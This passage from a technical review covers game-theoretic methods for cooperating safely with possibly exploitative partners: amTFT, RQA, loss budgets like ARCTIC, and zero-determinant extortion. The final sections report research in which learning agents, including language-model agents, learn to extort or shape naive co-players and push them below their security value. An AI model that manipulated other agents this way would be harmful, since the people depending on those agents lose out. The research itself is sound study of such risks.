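3. It adds up the debits. When the total passes a threshold T, it switches to the selfish policy for *k* steps. It uses further simulations to choose *k*, so that the punishment costs the partner more than α times the debit, with α above 1.
4. After *k* steps it goes back to cooperating, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

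If a partner has gained 1 point by taking the agent's coin and α is 2, the punishment has to last until the partner has lost more than 2 points. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, when the agent's estimates are exact, even an all-knowing selfish partner does best to cooperate whenever the agent is cooperating. This result requires that, in every situation, lasting cooperation is worth more than lasting defection by enough to outweigh the largest gain from a single deviation. Playing selfishly must also be a best reply to the agent's selfish play during punishment.

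The main test was the game of Coins on a five-by-five board. The table gives the row player's average total reward per game. "Grim" switches permanently to the selfish policy as soon as the partner's move differs from the cooperative policy's. Lerer and Peysakhovich based it on Munoz de Cote and Littman's threats.

| | Against always cooperate | Against selfish | Against amTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
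| Always cooperate | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Selfish | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |
| Grim | 109 | 2 | 33 |

Two amTFT agents cooperated almost as well as two unconditional cooperators. A partner also had good reason to cooperate with amTFT, since the partner got 65 by cooperating and 32 by being selfish. With an unconditional cooperator, a partner did better by being selfish, getting 109 rather than the 68 it got by cooperating.

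Grim behaved like the selfish policy against every partner. It treated any difference in route as a defection, even though two agents can walk different routes while collecting only their own coins. Because amTFT measured what the partner gained, it ignored harmless differences.

In the teacher experiment, another trained-exploiter test, the researchers fixed one player's policy and trained a new selfish agent against it, rewarding the agent for its own score. The agent learned to exploit an unconditional cooperator. It also learned to take every coin against the selfish policy, but slowly, because the experienced player left it few. Against amTFT, it learned to cooperate, and both players ended up better off. The researchers could not repeat this in their second game, a version of Pong, because training was unstable, so the evidence comes from one small game.

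Against the selfish policy, amTFT still scored 16 points less than a selfish player would have. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain in a footnote that the agent tries cooperation again after each punishment, so a defector exploits it infinitely often in an endless game. They suggest raising α each time, which would make the punishments longer and the attempts at cooperation rarer.

amTFT also misses harm that doesn't benefit the partner, because it counts only the partner's gains. When there is no penalty for delay, blue gains no points by scoring from the middle without waiting for yellow. amTFT would therefore add nothing to blue's debit, even though yellow loses 9 points. A malicious partner that gives up its own reward to do harm would likewise escape punishment.

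### Learning the game and the threats together

Both methods so far prepare their threats before they meet the partner. Jacq and colleagues designed Foolproof Cooperative Learning for players who have to discover the game as they play. Each player learns a cooperative plan that maximises the total reward, a way to retaliate against each of the others, and an estimate of what each of them could gain by defecting. The players rotate the roles in the cooperative plan, so that in a symmetric game everyone gets the same average. After a defection, they retaliate for

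K = (V_d − V_c) / (V_c − V_r), rounded up

rounds, where V_d, V_c and V_r are the defector's payoffs in a round of defecting, cooperating and suffering retaliation. In the side-route game, K is (8 − 7) / (7 − 4) = 1/3, which rounds up to one round. In their experiments, adding one more round than the formula requires made the method noticeably more robust.

Jacq and colleagues prove that no player can raise its long-run average reward by using a different learning method. In their tests, two standard selfish learners never did better against a foolproof player than another foolproof player did. But the game must be symmetric, and all players must see each other's moves and rewards. They must also announce when they are trying random moves, because otherwise an experiment looks like a defection. The proof covers only one deviator at a time, not a group that defects together, and it sets no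 limit on how much a player can lose while still learning.

Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (RQA), from October 2026, does without shared rewards and announcements. As *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* explains, the agent learns the value of each pair of moves from its own rewards and predicts how the partner will respond to each of its moves. It then estimates the partner's reward by asking what it would earn itself if the two swapped places:

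Q_C = Q(own move, partner's move) + α Q(partner's predicted move, own move)

The cooperative policy maximises this sum. The punishing policy maximises the difference instead, so the agent tries both to do well and to hurt the partner. Swapping places makes sense only if both players have the same moves and face the same kind of game, although their payoffs may differ.

Under RQA, an agent decides when to punish based on its own losses. It keeps a running total, adding at each step how much worse the partner's move was for it than a cooperative move would have been. Good behaviour reduces the total, but never below zero. When the total passes a threshold, the agent punishes for a fixed number of steps and then returns to cooperation. Because the agent counts its own losses, it can detect a partner who harms it without profiting.

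The experiments paired RQA with an agent trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. One of the games was the Traveller's Dilemma, in which each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less.

| Game | Cooperative-only RQA and PPO, separate rewards | Two PPO agents, total | Switching RQA and PPO, total | Highest possible total |
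|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.7 and 3.7 | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 2.9 and 3.8 | 4 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveller's Dilemma | 4.9 and 8.5 | 14 | 16.8 | 20 |

Without the punishing policy, RQA averaged 0.7 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, below the security value of 1. With the policy, the PPO agent learned to cooperate almost completely in the first two games, even though both agents were still learning. The total of 5.99 in the Prisoner's Dilemma also rules out exploitation, since only mutual cooperation gives a total of 6.

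Punishment helped less in CleanUp-Lite, where two agents pick apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, and can zap each other out of action for five rounds. The total reward was 14 with two PPO agents, 18 when cooperative-only RQA replaced one of them, and 16 when the switching version did. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Still, the switching agent attempted nearly twice as many zaps as the cooperative one, and a zapped agent can't clean.

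### Accidents and false alarms

Tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating in the side-route game and one takes the middle by accident. In the next round, the other copies it while the first returns to the side. They then take turns exploiting each other and average (8 − 1) / 2 = 3.5 points a round, less than the 4 they would get by always defecting. This continues until another accident breaks the pattern. After a mistake, two grim-trigger players do slightly better, getting 4 points a round, but they can never return to the 7 they got by cooperating.

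amTFT doesn't get stuck in this way, because it forgives after a fixed time. Its threshold T also lets small errors pass, but a higher T gives a dishonest partner more to take before each punishment. Raising α deters the partner more strongly and makes each false alarm more expensive.

An agent can also match the strength of its response to the offence. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) built an agent that can blend a cooperative and a selfish policy in any proportion. A trained network estimates how cooperative the partner is from its recent moves, and the agent responds with a slightly more cooperative blend. If it misjudges the partner a little, its response is only a little too harsh, and two such agents can gradually return to full cooperation. However, a partner that stays half-cooperative always receives slightly more cooperation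 than it gives.

Mistakes are hardest to tell from defections when the agreement itself involves chance. If a partner has agreed to take the longer way in a random half of the rounds, it will take the short way five times running in one case out of 32 without cheating. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, have the players run a statistical test on each other's moves and punish permanently once the evidence is strong enough. They offer two versions:

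- In the first, the players test after every round. The probability of ever punishing an innocent partner stays below a limit chosen in advance, and the expected time to detect a cheat is finite. The guarantee covers only partners who deviate in the same way all the time.
- In the second, the players test after each block of rounds. This deters every kind of deviation, including cheating that changes from round to round, but it no longer limits the chance of a false punishment over the whole game.

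Both versions can sustain nearly any payoffs that the folk theorem allows if the players are patient enough. But the first lets a clever cheat vary its behaviour, and the second will sometimes end a good partnership for no reason.

### When punishing costs the punisher

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting both punishes an opponent and protects the player. Its only drawback is that the players miss out on cooperation if the opponent would have returned to it sooner.

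In Chicken, a player attacks by going straight and defends by swerving. A punisher who carries out a threat therefore gets less than its security value for as long as the opponent keeps going straight, so the risk is greatest against an opponent who doesn't respond to threats.

Jacq and colleagues' experiment with three players has the same feature. The players can share a cake, rob it or poison it. Sharing gives each a third, and a lone robber gets a half. By poisoning the cake, the other two can leave everyone, including themselves, with nothing in the next round. By the formula for K, one poisoned round is enough, because the robber loses a third of a cake, more than the sixth it gained by robbing. By then, each punisher has gone two rounds without cake. In the experiment, one kind of selfish learner learned to share with two foolproof players.

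A partner may doubt a threat that would hurt the player who carries it out. Subgame perfection addresses this by requiring that following the strategy be a best response after every history, including those in which a player has just defected. Garrido-Merchán states the subgame-perfect version of the folk theorem, which Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1986. In the two-player case, both players accept low payoffs for a limited number of rounds after a defection and then return to cooperation. If either skips the punishment, it starts again. The punisher accepts its losses because refusing would delay the return to cooperation. This works on a patient partner who understands the arrangement, but it doesn't protect the punisher from an opponent who never gives in.

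A cautious player can limit itself to punishments that don't take it below its security value, such as playing its defence strategy. These punishments are enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, but not in Chicken, where the defence strategy is to give way.

### Losses before the first retaliation

Retaliation always comes after at least one loss. In the side-route game, a player can't react within the round because the defection ends the round. A method like amTFT, which retaliates during the game, works only if the game continues after the defection.

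How much this matters depends on how long the players stay together. Suppose some partners use tit-for-tat, the rest always take the middle, and a player can't tell them apart in advance. Over 30 rounds, a tit-for-tat player gets 210 points with a tit-for-tat partner and 115 with a partner who always takes the middle. A player who always takes the middle gets 124 and 120, respectively. Tit-for-tat therefore does better on average if more than about one partner in 18 uses it. If every partner leaves after one round, players can't retaliate, and taking the middle scores more whatever the partner does.

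## Safe cooperation through a limited budget for losses

A tit-for-tat player can lose half a point per round to an alternating opponent for as long as the game lasts. A player can prevent this by keeping a budget for losses and yielding only when the budget covers the most it could lose by yielding, which is 5 points in the side-route game. Suppose the player starts with a budget of 5. After each round, it adds to the budget the payoff it could expect against the opponent's actual move and subtracts its security value of 4.

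Against an opponent who always takes the middle, the player yields once, which empties the budget, and then takes the middle in every later round. Over 30 rounds it gets 115 points, the same as tit-for-tat or grim trigger. But it also gets at least 115 against every other opponent, including the one that holds tit-for-tat to 101. The budget always equals the starting amount plus the player's total gain or loss relative to the security value v, so after *n* rounds

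total expected payoff = *n*v + final budget − starting budget

The player never risks more than the budget contains, so the final budget can't be negative. The total therefore can't fall below *n*v by more than the starting budget.

The budget also lets the player forgive defections. If both players yield for ten rounds, gains of 3 points a round raise the budget to 35, enough to cover seven defections. A grim-trigger player would stop cooperating permanently after the first defection, even if it was an accident.

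### Risking what an opponent has given away

Researchers developed this method for zero-sum games, where a player who leaves its safe strategy to exploit an opponent's mistakes can be exploited in turn. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed a rule called Safe Policy Selection. In each round, the player considers all strategies that can lose at most the current budget ε, and picks the one that does best against its model of the opponent. It then updates the budget:

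new ε = ε + f + V − v

V is the strategy's expected payoff against the opponent's observed move, and f is an extra allowance that shrinks over time. The total expected loss can't exceed the sum of the allowances. In rock-paper-scissors, McCracken and Bowling's allowance for round *t* is 1/*t* points, so the allowances add up to about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds.

In a test of the rule, 24 rock-paper-scissors programs designed to predict their opponents' moves each played 1,000 rounds against every other competitor, with and without the limit on losses. The limit significantly improved the scores of 15 programs and did not significantly lower any. Five programs finished below zero without the limit, but all 24 finished above zero with it.

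*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that a player can sometimes exploit an opponent without an initial budget for losses. According to Jeary and Turrini, this disproved Ganzfried and Sandholm's earlier conjecture that exploiting an opponent always meant risking a payoff below the value of the game. The budget starts at zero and grows only through "gifts", mistakes by the opponent that raise the player's expected payoff above its security value. In one version, the player waits until the gifts cover the full risk of its most profitable counter-strategy before playing it. In another, called Risk What You've Won in Expectation, it plays the most profitable counter-strategy whose risk the gifts already cover.

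Gifts are measured in expectation, so a lucky win doesn't add to the budget. Suppose a player chooses at random in the first round of rock-paper-scissors, which wins a third of the time and loses a third of the time. If it risks each win in the second round and the opponent takes it back, the player's expected total is −1/3, because nothing makes up for its first-round losses. When part of the opponent's strategy stays hidden, as in poker, the player assumes that the opponent would have played as well as possible in the situations that didn't arise.

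Gifts are common in social dilemmas but impossible in rock-paper-scissors, because random play there averages zero against every strategy. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner who cooperates with a defector makes a gift of 3 points, enough to cover three rounds of cooperation. In Chicken, the safe move is to swerve, so gifts cover the risk of going straight, and the budget limits how long a player can keep going straight against an opponent who never swerves.

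For zero-sum games, *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) computes the best response to each proposed counter-strategy in the full game and uses the measured risk to decide, between hands, what to play next. The measured risk is exact, but the method requires a game small enough to solve.

### The ARCTIC method

Roman and colleagues applied the principle to cooperation in Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation (ARCTIC). Risk capital is the amount a player is willing to lose. Cooperating puts some of it at risk. If the partner also cooperates, the player gets back more than it risked and can invest the profit in further cooperation.

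The player combines two beliefs about its opponent. Under the adversarial belief, the opponent does whatever hurts the player most. Under the cooperative belief, the opponent cooperates in all later rounds if the player now cooperates with at least some probability *x*, and defects in all later rounds if it doesn't. The method works as follows:

1. The player calculates its security value v and sets its budget ε to 0.
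2. It gives the cooperative belief a weight of ε and the adversarial belief a weight of 1 − ε.
3. It plays the best response to this mixture.
4. It adds its expected payoff to ε, subtracts v, and caps the result at 1.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 in every round.

With a budget of 0 the player plays for the worst case, and with a budget of 1 it trusts its partner completely. Capping the budget only discards winnings, so it doesn't weaken the guarantee. Roman and colleagues tested the method on the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt with payoffs divided by four, so they run from 0 to 1 and the security value is 0.25 per round.

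They base their claim that the algorithm is safe on Ganzfried and Sandholm's results and don't prove it separately. Step 3 doesn't quite fit those results, because the best response to the mixture can risk more than the budget. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with their discount factor of 0.9, a player with many rounds ahead prefers full cooperation as soon as ε reaches 0.25 / 6.75, or about 0.04, because it expects a large reward later if the partner turns out to be cooperative. But cooperating with a defector loses 0.25, which would reduce the budget to about −0.21.

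A player that defects whenever its budget is zero or negative can overdraw by at most 0.21, so its total shortfall is at most the starting budget plus 0.21, however long the game lasts. It can avoid overdrawing altogether by capping its probability of cooperating at ε divided by 0.25, as Roman and colleagues do in their theorem.

### How a hundredth of a point grows

The theorem concerns how quickly a small starting budget can grow. This example uses the undivided payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma (4, 3, 1 and 0) to make the arithmetic easier. Suppose the player starts with a budget of 0.01 points. Its partner defects in the first round and then cooperates with the probability the player used in the previous round.

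1. Cooperating with probability α against a defector loses α points on average, so a budget of 0.01 lets the player cooperate with probability 0.01 in round 1. The partner defects, and the budget falls to 0.
2. In round 2, the player has nothing to risk and defects. The partner now cooperates with probability 0.01, which is worth 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 points to the player.
3. In round 3, the player can cooperate with probability 0.03. Two rounds later it can afford three times as much again.

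| Round | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget before the round | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 2.43 |
| Probability of cooperating | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 1 |

From round 11 the player cooperates every time, and from round 12 the partner does too. Over 100 rounds the player gets about 279 points, compared with 297 if it had cooperated from the start and 100 if it had always defected. The 18-point shortfall from cooperating late doesn't grow with the length of the game, so it is 6% of the possible total over 100 rounds and 0.6% over 1,000. Against a constant defector, the player loses only its starting budget of 0.01. With a starting budget a hundred times smaller, it reaches full cooperation eight rounds later.

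Roman and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that in each round the player's expected payoff exceeds v by at most *d* times its probability of cooperating in the previous round. The probability of cooperating can then grow by at most a factor of

Φ = (1 + √(1 + 4C)) / 2, where C = *d* / (P − S)

per round. In the example, *d* is 3 and P − S is 1, so Φ is about 2.3. The player in the table manages an average of about 1.7 because it also has to pay for its own cooperation, which the assumption leaves out. The number of rounds before full cooperation depends on the logarithm of the starting budget and, once the game is long enough, not on its length. There is a slip in the proof, which starts the sequence at ε where its own formula gives ε / (P − S). Correcting it shifts the number of rounds by a constant.

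### A partner who sees only moves

The partner in this example responds to the player's probability of cooperating, which real partners can rarely observe. Roman and colleagues make the same assumption. They describe their cooperative belief as similar to tit-for-tat, except that the opponent can see the player's intended probabilities.

The player scores much less if the partner defects first and then copies the player's actual moves. Until the player has cooperated once, this partner behaves exactly like a constant defector. A player who may lose only 0.01 points to a constant defector has at most a 1% chance of ever cooperating with it, so in at least 99% of games this pair never starts cooperating. The player averages about 102 points over 100 rounds instead of 279.

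A starting budget of one full point solves the problem. The player can then cooperate outright in the first round, and it goes on to get 295 points with this partner. It still guarantees itself 99 of the 100 points it could have secured by always defecting. The budget has to cover one whole act of cooperation. If the partner cooperates first, as an ordinary tit-for-tat player does, the player needs no starting budget, because the first round already brings a gift of 3 points.

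Two ARCTIC players who start with a budget of zero can only wait for a mistake. In Roman and colleagues' simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where 5% of moves were random, the budgets of two such players grew, but more slowly than when an ARCTIC player faced tit-for-tat.

### What trained agents scored

Roman and colleagues also trained neural-network agents and had them play 100 rounds against each other. These included an ordinary self-interested learner, an agent that learned under the cooperative belief alone, and ARCTIC agents that learned under the mixture with a starting budget of either 0 or the full 1. The adversary in effect always defected. Each result averages 300 games across agents from three training runs. The guaranteed total is 25 in both games. Constant mutual cooperation yields 75 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 100 in the Stag Hunt.

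| Agent | Prisoner's Dilemma, against itself | Prisoner's Dilemma, against adversary | Stag Hunt, against itself | Stag Hunt, against adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 25.01 | 25.00 | 99.53 | 0.13 |
| Cooperative belief only | 55.21 | 9.89 | 98.66 | 0.34 |
| ARCTIC, no starting budget | 34.12 | 24.82 | 27.02 | 24.85 |
| ARCTIC, full starting budget | 45.35 | 24.64 | 73.36 | 24.60 |

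In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ARCTIC lost 0.18 points against the adversary over the whole game, less than the 0.25 points an agent loses by cooperating once with a defector. The agent with only the cooperative belief lost about 15 points.

Two ARCTIC agents cooperated much less than the theorem might suggest, in about 18% of rounds with no starting budget and 41% with a full one. The agent with only the cooperative belief cooperated in about 60% of rounds, whether it faced a copy of itself or the adversary. These rates can be calculated from the scores because cooperating in this Prisoner's Dilemma always lowers a player's own payoff by 0.25 and raises the partner's by 0.75.

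Part of the gap comes from the training settings. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with the cooperative belief has no reason to cooperate with a probability above the threshold *x*. Roman and colleagues note that *x* should be 1 to produce full cooperation, but they trained the agents with *x* = 0.5. Two agents who cooperate half the time get 50 points each, so the score of 45.35 is close to the most this setting encourages.

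The lower score of 34.12 has another cause, which is that the agents' cooperation was still increasing when the game ended. A longer game would probably have given them a higher average. With a starting budget of zero, the theorem predicts no cooperation, since there is no budget to grow. The agents cooperated anyway, presumably because their policies were partly random.

Safety reduced payoffs far more in the Stag Hunt. Ordinary learners cooperated almost perfectly, whereas two ARCTIC agents without a starting budget got barely more than the security value. In the simulations, which used calculated best responses and random mistakes, ARCTIC learned to cooperate fully in the Stag Hunt within 100 rounds if *x* was high enough. The trained agents' failure may therefore have more to do with how they learned than with the budget.

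In the Stag Hunt, ARCTIC scored 94.31 with an ordinary learner as its partner, nearly as much as the 99.53 that another ordinary learner would have scored. Against the adversary, it scored about 25 points more than an ordinary learner. ARCTIC therefore has the higher average if more than about 17% of partners are adversaries and the rest are ordinary learners. However, its caution lowers its partner's score more than its own. The ordinary learner scored only 78.61 with ARCTIC because it kept hunting the stag while ARCTIC sometimes hunted hares.

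### What a full starting budget still guarantees

A budget of 1 gives no protection within a single round, because payoffs run from 0 to 1 and no policy can fall short by more than 1. Over 100 rounds, however, a player who never risks more than its remaining budget is guaranteed at least 25 − 1 = 24 points. In either game, the budget allows four full acts of cooperation with a constant defector before the player stops cooperating. ARCTIC's looser rule for choosing moves could lower the guarantee in the Prisoner's Dilemma by a further 0.21 points.

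The trained agents lost much less, finishing 0.36 points below the guaranteed 25 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.40 below it in the Stag Hunt. The full budget raised their scores against copies of themselves by 11 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 46 in the Stag Hunt. A player can spread the budget over several rounds but can spend it only once, so Roman and colleagues' statement that the budget increases risk only in the first round is not strictly correct.

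These measurements support the guarantee but do not prove that it holds for the trained agents, because a neural network only approximates the best response and a constant defector never gives the agent a gift. An exploiter trained against ARCTIC could try cooperating until the agent's budget was large, then look for situations in which the agent kept cooperating after spending it.

### Knowing the security value and getting a fair share

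Roman and colleagues say that their method depends on knowing the security value and on having a clear notion of cooperation, both of which are harder to obtain in larger games. An error in the security value enters the budget in every round. Suppose a player in the side-route game believes that its security value is 3 when it is really 4. Whenever both players take the middle, it credits itself with 1 point it has not won. After four such rounds its budget allows it to yield, and against an opponent who never leaves the middle it will yield every fifth round for the rest of the game.

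Jeary and Turrini's "prime-safe" standard suggests a remedy, because it measures the budget against the worst-case payoff of a fallback strategy. This payoff can be found by computing a best response to one fixed strategy, without solving the whole game. The same way of tracking the budget would work in a social dilemma, since it depends only on the player's own payoffs, but it would guarantee the player only what the fallback strategy guarantees.

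Cooperation is harder to define in longer games, which rarely have a single cooperative move. Roman and colleagues counted a round played by their trained agents as cooperative if the reward exceeded the security value. In a game like Coins, a player can pass that test by luck, because a coin of its own colour appeared nearby. There may also be several successful ways to cooperate, and agents from different designers would have to agree on one or adapt to each other.

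A budget also doesn't guarantee a fair share. In the side-route game, a round in which both players yield adds 3 points to the budget, and an exploited yield removes 5. An opponent can therefore take the middle in three of every eight rounds and leave the player with only its security value. This split is about as unequal as threats can sustain.

### Other guarantees when interests partly overlap

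Before ARCTIC, Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* described a method for players who predict what an opponent will do. The player chooses a safety margin based on how much risk it will accept. The method then balances the best response to the prediction against a guaranteed worst-case payoff, taking into account how much the player trusts the prediction. A cautious player could use it to cooperate with someone it expects to cooperate. It gives the same kind of worst-case guarantee as ARCTIC, but a fixed margin doesn't grow with the player's winnings.

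*Safe Equilibrium* describes a related approach, the restricted Nash response, in which the opponent follows the player's prediction with some probability and otherwise plays a best response. In zero-sum games, this is equivalent to choosing the best ε-safe reply to the prediction for some ε. The paper extends the approach to other games by modeling each opponent the same way. The equivalence does not hold in general in these games, because an opponent's best response may not be the strategy that hurts the player most. The player can therefore still lose heavily to an opponent who wants to harm it.

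Another recent paper, *The Price of Paranoia*, studies how to preserve cooperation in the repeated Stag Hunt. If a learner's cooperation falls below a critical level, ordinary learning drives it down further and it never recovers. The paper looks for a learning rule that keeps cooperation above that level with high probability, even though the learner can't see its partner's rewards or learning method. This is nearly the opposite of ARCTIC's problem, because a learner that abandons cooperation too easily is safe from exploitation but loses the benefits of a good partnership.

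Information gathered in advance can also reduce the need to take risks. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) study a player who has to cooperate with an unfamiliar member of a population in a game of limited length. They show that assuming partners are socially rational isn't enough to guarantee success from the first meeting. But the player can learn an effective strategy by watching members of the population interact, and it may need far fewer observations than it would to imitate them.

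### Starting with small favours

An older way to build trust is to start with small favours and raise the stakes as the partner returns them. The stakes grow exponentially, as in ARCTIC, but this method needs no visible probabilities because the partner can see how large a favour is. Suppose each player can give up any amount up to 1 point, and the partner gains twice that amount. A player with a budget of 0.01 gives up 0.01. If the partner returns a favour of the same size, the player receives 0.02 and can risk that next time. The stakes double with each exchange, so the eighth favour can be the full 1 point.

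If the partner keeps the eighth favour and returns nothing, the player loses 1 point from a budget that has grown to 1.28. Its total is still higher than if it had never started. A player who raises the stakes on a fixed schedule can't be sure of this, because the next favour may be larger than everything it has gained so far. But a partner's response to small favours doesn't reveal what it will do when more is at stake, because a partner who plans to cheat once does best to return the small favours and wait for a large one.

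The side-route player can't divide its concession within a round, but it could start with rounds in which the goals are worth less, if the players have any influence over the goals' values. Otherwise, the smallest concession it can make with certainty risks 5 points.

Starting small also helps when partners can leave. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2024) studies large anonymous groups in which anyone can end a partnership and find a new partner who knows nothing of their history. Retaliation fails because a defector can leave before the partner responds. The paper's remedy is a "hazing" period at the start of each partnership, in which the players defect and then cooperate at a lower level before cooperating fully. Anyone who defects and leaves must repeat this period with the next partner, which makes cheating unprofitable, but honest players also receive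 lower payoffs at the start.

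## Opponents who cooperate only on unequal terms

Retaliation and loss budgets both limit how long an opponent can profit by defecting against a cooperator. They offer much less protection against an opponent who cooperates part of the time and leaves the other player slightly better off than if both had defected. A player who adapts to raise its own score will then keep cooperating, however unequal the terms, because any alternative would lower its score. That score stays above the player's security value but is far lower than it would be under mutual cooperation.

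### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

One player can enforce such terms alone, as Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered. Their players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely. Mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The security value is therefore 1. An extortioner chooses a factor χ above 1 and plays so that the long-run average scores satisfy

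extortioner's score − 1 = χ × (other's score − 1)

With χ = 3, the extortioner gains 3 points for every point that the other player earns above the security value.

The strategy depends only on the previous round. It takes the extortioner's own last move, counted as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and adds [(E − 1) − 3(O − 1)] / 26, where E is the extortioner's last payoff and O is the other player's.

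| Last round | Payoffs (extortioner, other) | Payoff difference | Chance that the extortioner cooperates now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0, 5 | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the other cooperated | 5, 0 | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The extortioner's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so the corrections must average zero over a long game. The payoff differences then average zero too, which is the relation above. This holds however the other player behaves. Press and Dyson prove the relation by showing that a certain determinant is zero, and they call the whole family "zero-determinant" strategies. Any divisor of 13 or more would enforce the same relation.

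The other player can still choose how much both of them earn:

| Other player's strategy | Other's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin every round | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Against a full cooperator, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The cooperator earns 3 × 7/11 = 1.91 points per round, the most any strategy can earn against this extortioner. Compared with mutual cooperation, the cooperator loses 1.09 points per round and the extortioner gains 0.73.

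Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with χ = 1, so it forces the two scores to be equal. Against an extortioner, both players therefore score 1, because no other equal scores satisfy the extortioner's relation. A longer memory doesn't help either. Press and Dyson prove that against an opponent who remembers one round, any strategy with a longer memory does exactly as well as some strategy that remembers one round.

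A greedier extortioner gets more from a full cooperator, but always less than 13/3 (about 4.33). As χ grows, the cooperator's average payoff falls towards 1, where the cooperator would have no reason to cooperate.

In the side-route game, an extortioner with χ = 3 would take the middle in 24% of rounds against a partner who always yields. The extortioner would average 7.24 points and the partner 5.08. Mutual cooperation would give each player 7, and the security value is 4.

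### Who gives in

Press and Dyson distinguish opponents who adjust their play to raise their own score from opponents who realise that the extortioner might change too. They simulated the first kind against an extortioner with χ = 5, letting the player change its strategy in small steps that each raised its score. In all ten runs they show, the player ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 points to the extortioner's 3.94, though they have no proof that this always happens.

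Whether a gradual learner that starts by always defecting moves towards cooperation depends partly on the payoffs. According to their formula, the learner gains from its first small step towards cooperation only if the sucker's and temptation payoffs add up to more than twice the punishment payoff. This condition holds in their game, where 0 + 5 is more than 2. It fails in the side-route game, where −1 + 8 is less than 8, so the learner would go on defecting.

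An opponent who expects the extortioner to react faces something like the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing hurts both players, but it may persuade the extortioner to lower χ. Refusal achieves nothing if the extortioner's strategy is fixed.

People give in to extortion under some conditions. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the game was long and the players knew they faced a machine, an extortionate program scored higher than a generous one. Over half of the extortionate programs scored higher than the payoff from mutual cooperation.

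Extortioners do badly against each other. Each enforces its own relation between the two scores, and the only scores that satisfy both relations are 1 and 1. An extortioner could avoid this by recognising other extortioners and treating them differently. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that this wouldn't work for long, because opposing strategies would evolve to counteract the recognition. *Outlearning extortioners* studies "unbending" strategies, which refuse to adapt to an extortioner, as a way to bring about fairness and cooperation.

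### Learning agents that discover extortion

In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its moves partly for their effect on what the other player will learn. The best-known early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), explicitly models the opponent's next learning step. A later method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), doesn't use such a model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that agents trained with M-FOS found zero-determinant extortion without being given the formula.

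Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, examined how this happens. They paired two kinds of agent in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the cooperator gets −1:

- A naive learner sees only the current game and updates its policy after each batch of games.
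- A learning-aware agent remembers a long series of games and learns from the total reward over all of them. It can therefore find out that a move today changes how the naive learner plays tomorrow.

The learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even when they began by always defecting. Over a series of games, they first encouraged the naive learner to cooperate, then exploited its cooperation towards the end. Agents trained with M-FOS in the same setting defected from the start and earned less.

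The same happened in CleanUp-lite, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. The naive learners did more of the cleaning and zapped their partners less often, and they earned more with these partners than with agents trained by the older methods. Like the victim in Press and Dyson's game, they were better off giving in than fighting, even though they did most of the work.

Shaping can also push a victim below its security value, which a fixed extortion strategy cannot do to a player who replies well. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), two language models that learned independently ended up defecting against each other in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and averaged 1 each. When one of them learned to shape the other, the shaper averaged 3.96 and its opponent 0.1. The shaper cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating,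 and then slowly withdrew its cooperation. The opponent had not learned to defect, which would have earned it about 1.

Agents that adapt within a single game are vulnerable in a similar way. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, an exploiter took the larger share of the reward when playing against frozen agents that could still adapt within a game. With A2C, a standard training method, the exploiter averaged about 1.25 per round, compared with 1 from mutual cooperation. With a method that plans using a learned model of the game, it averaged about 0.9, which was still the larger share but of a smaller total. The first exploiter may have been better, or the second victim may have been harder to exploit.

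### How mutual extortion can turn into cooperation

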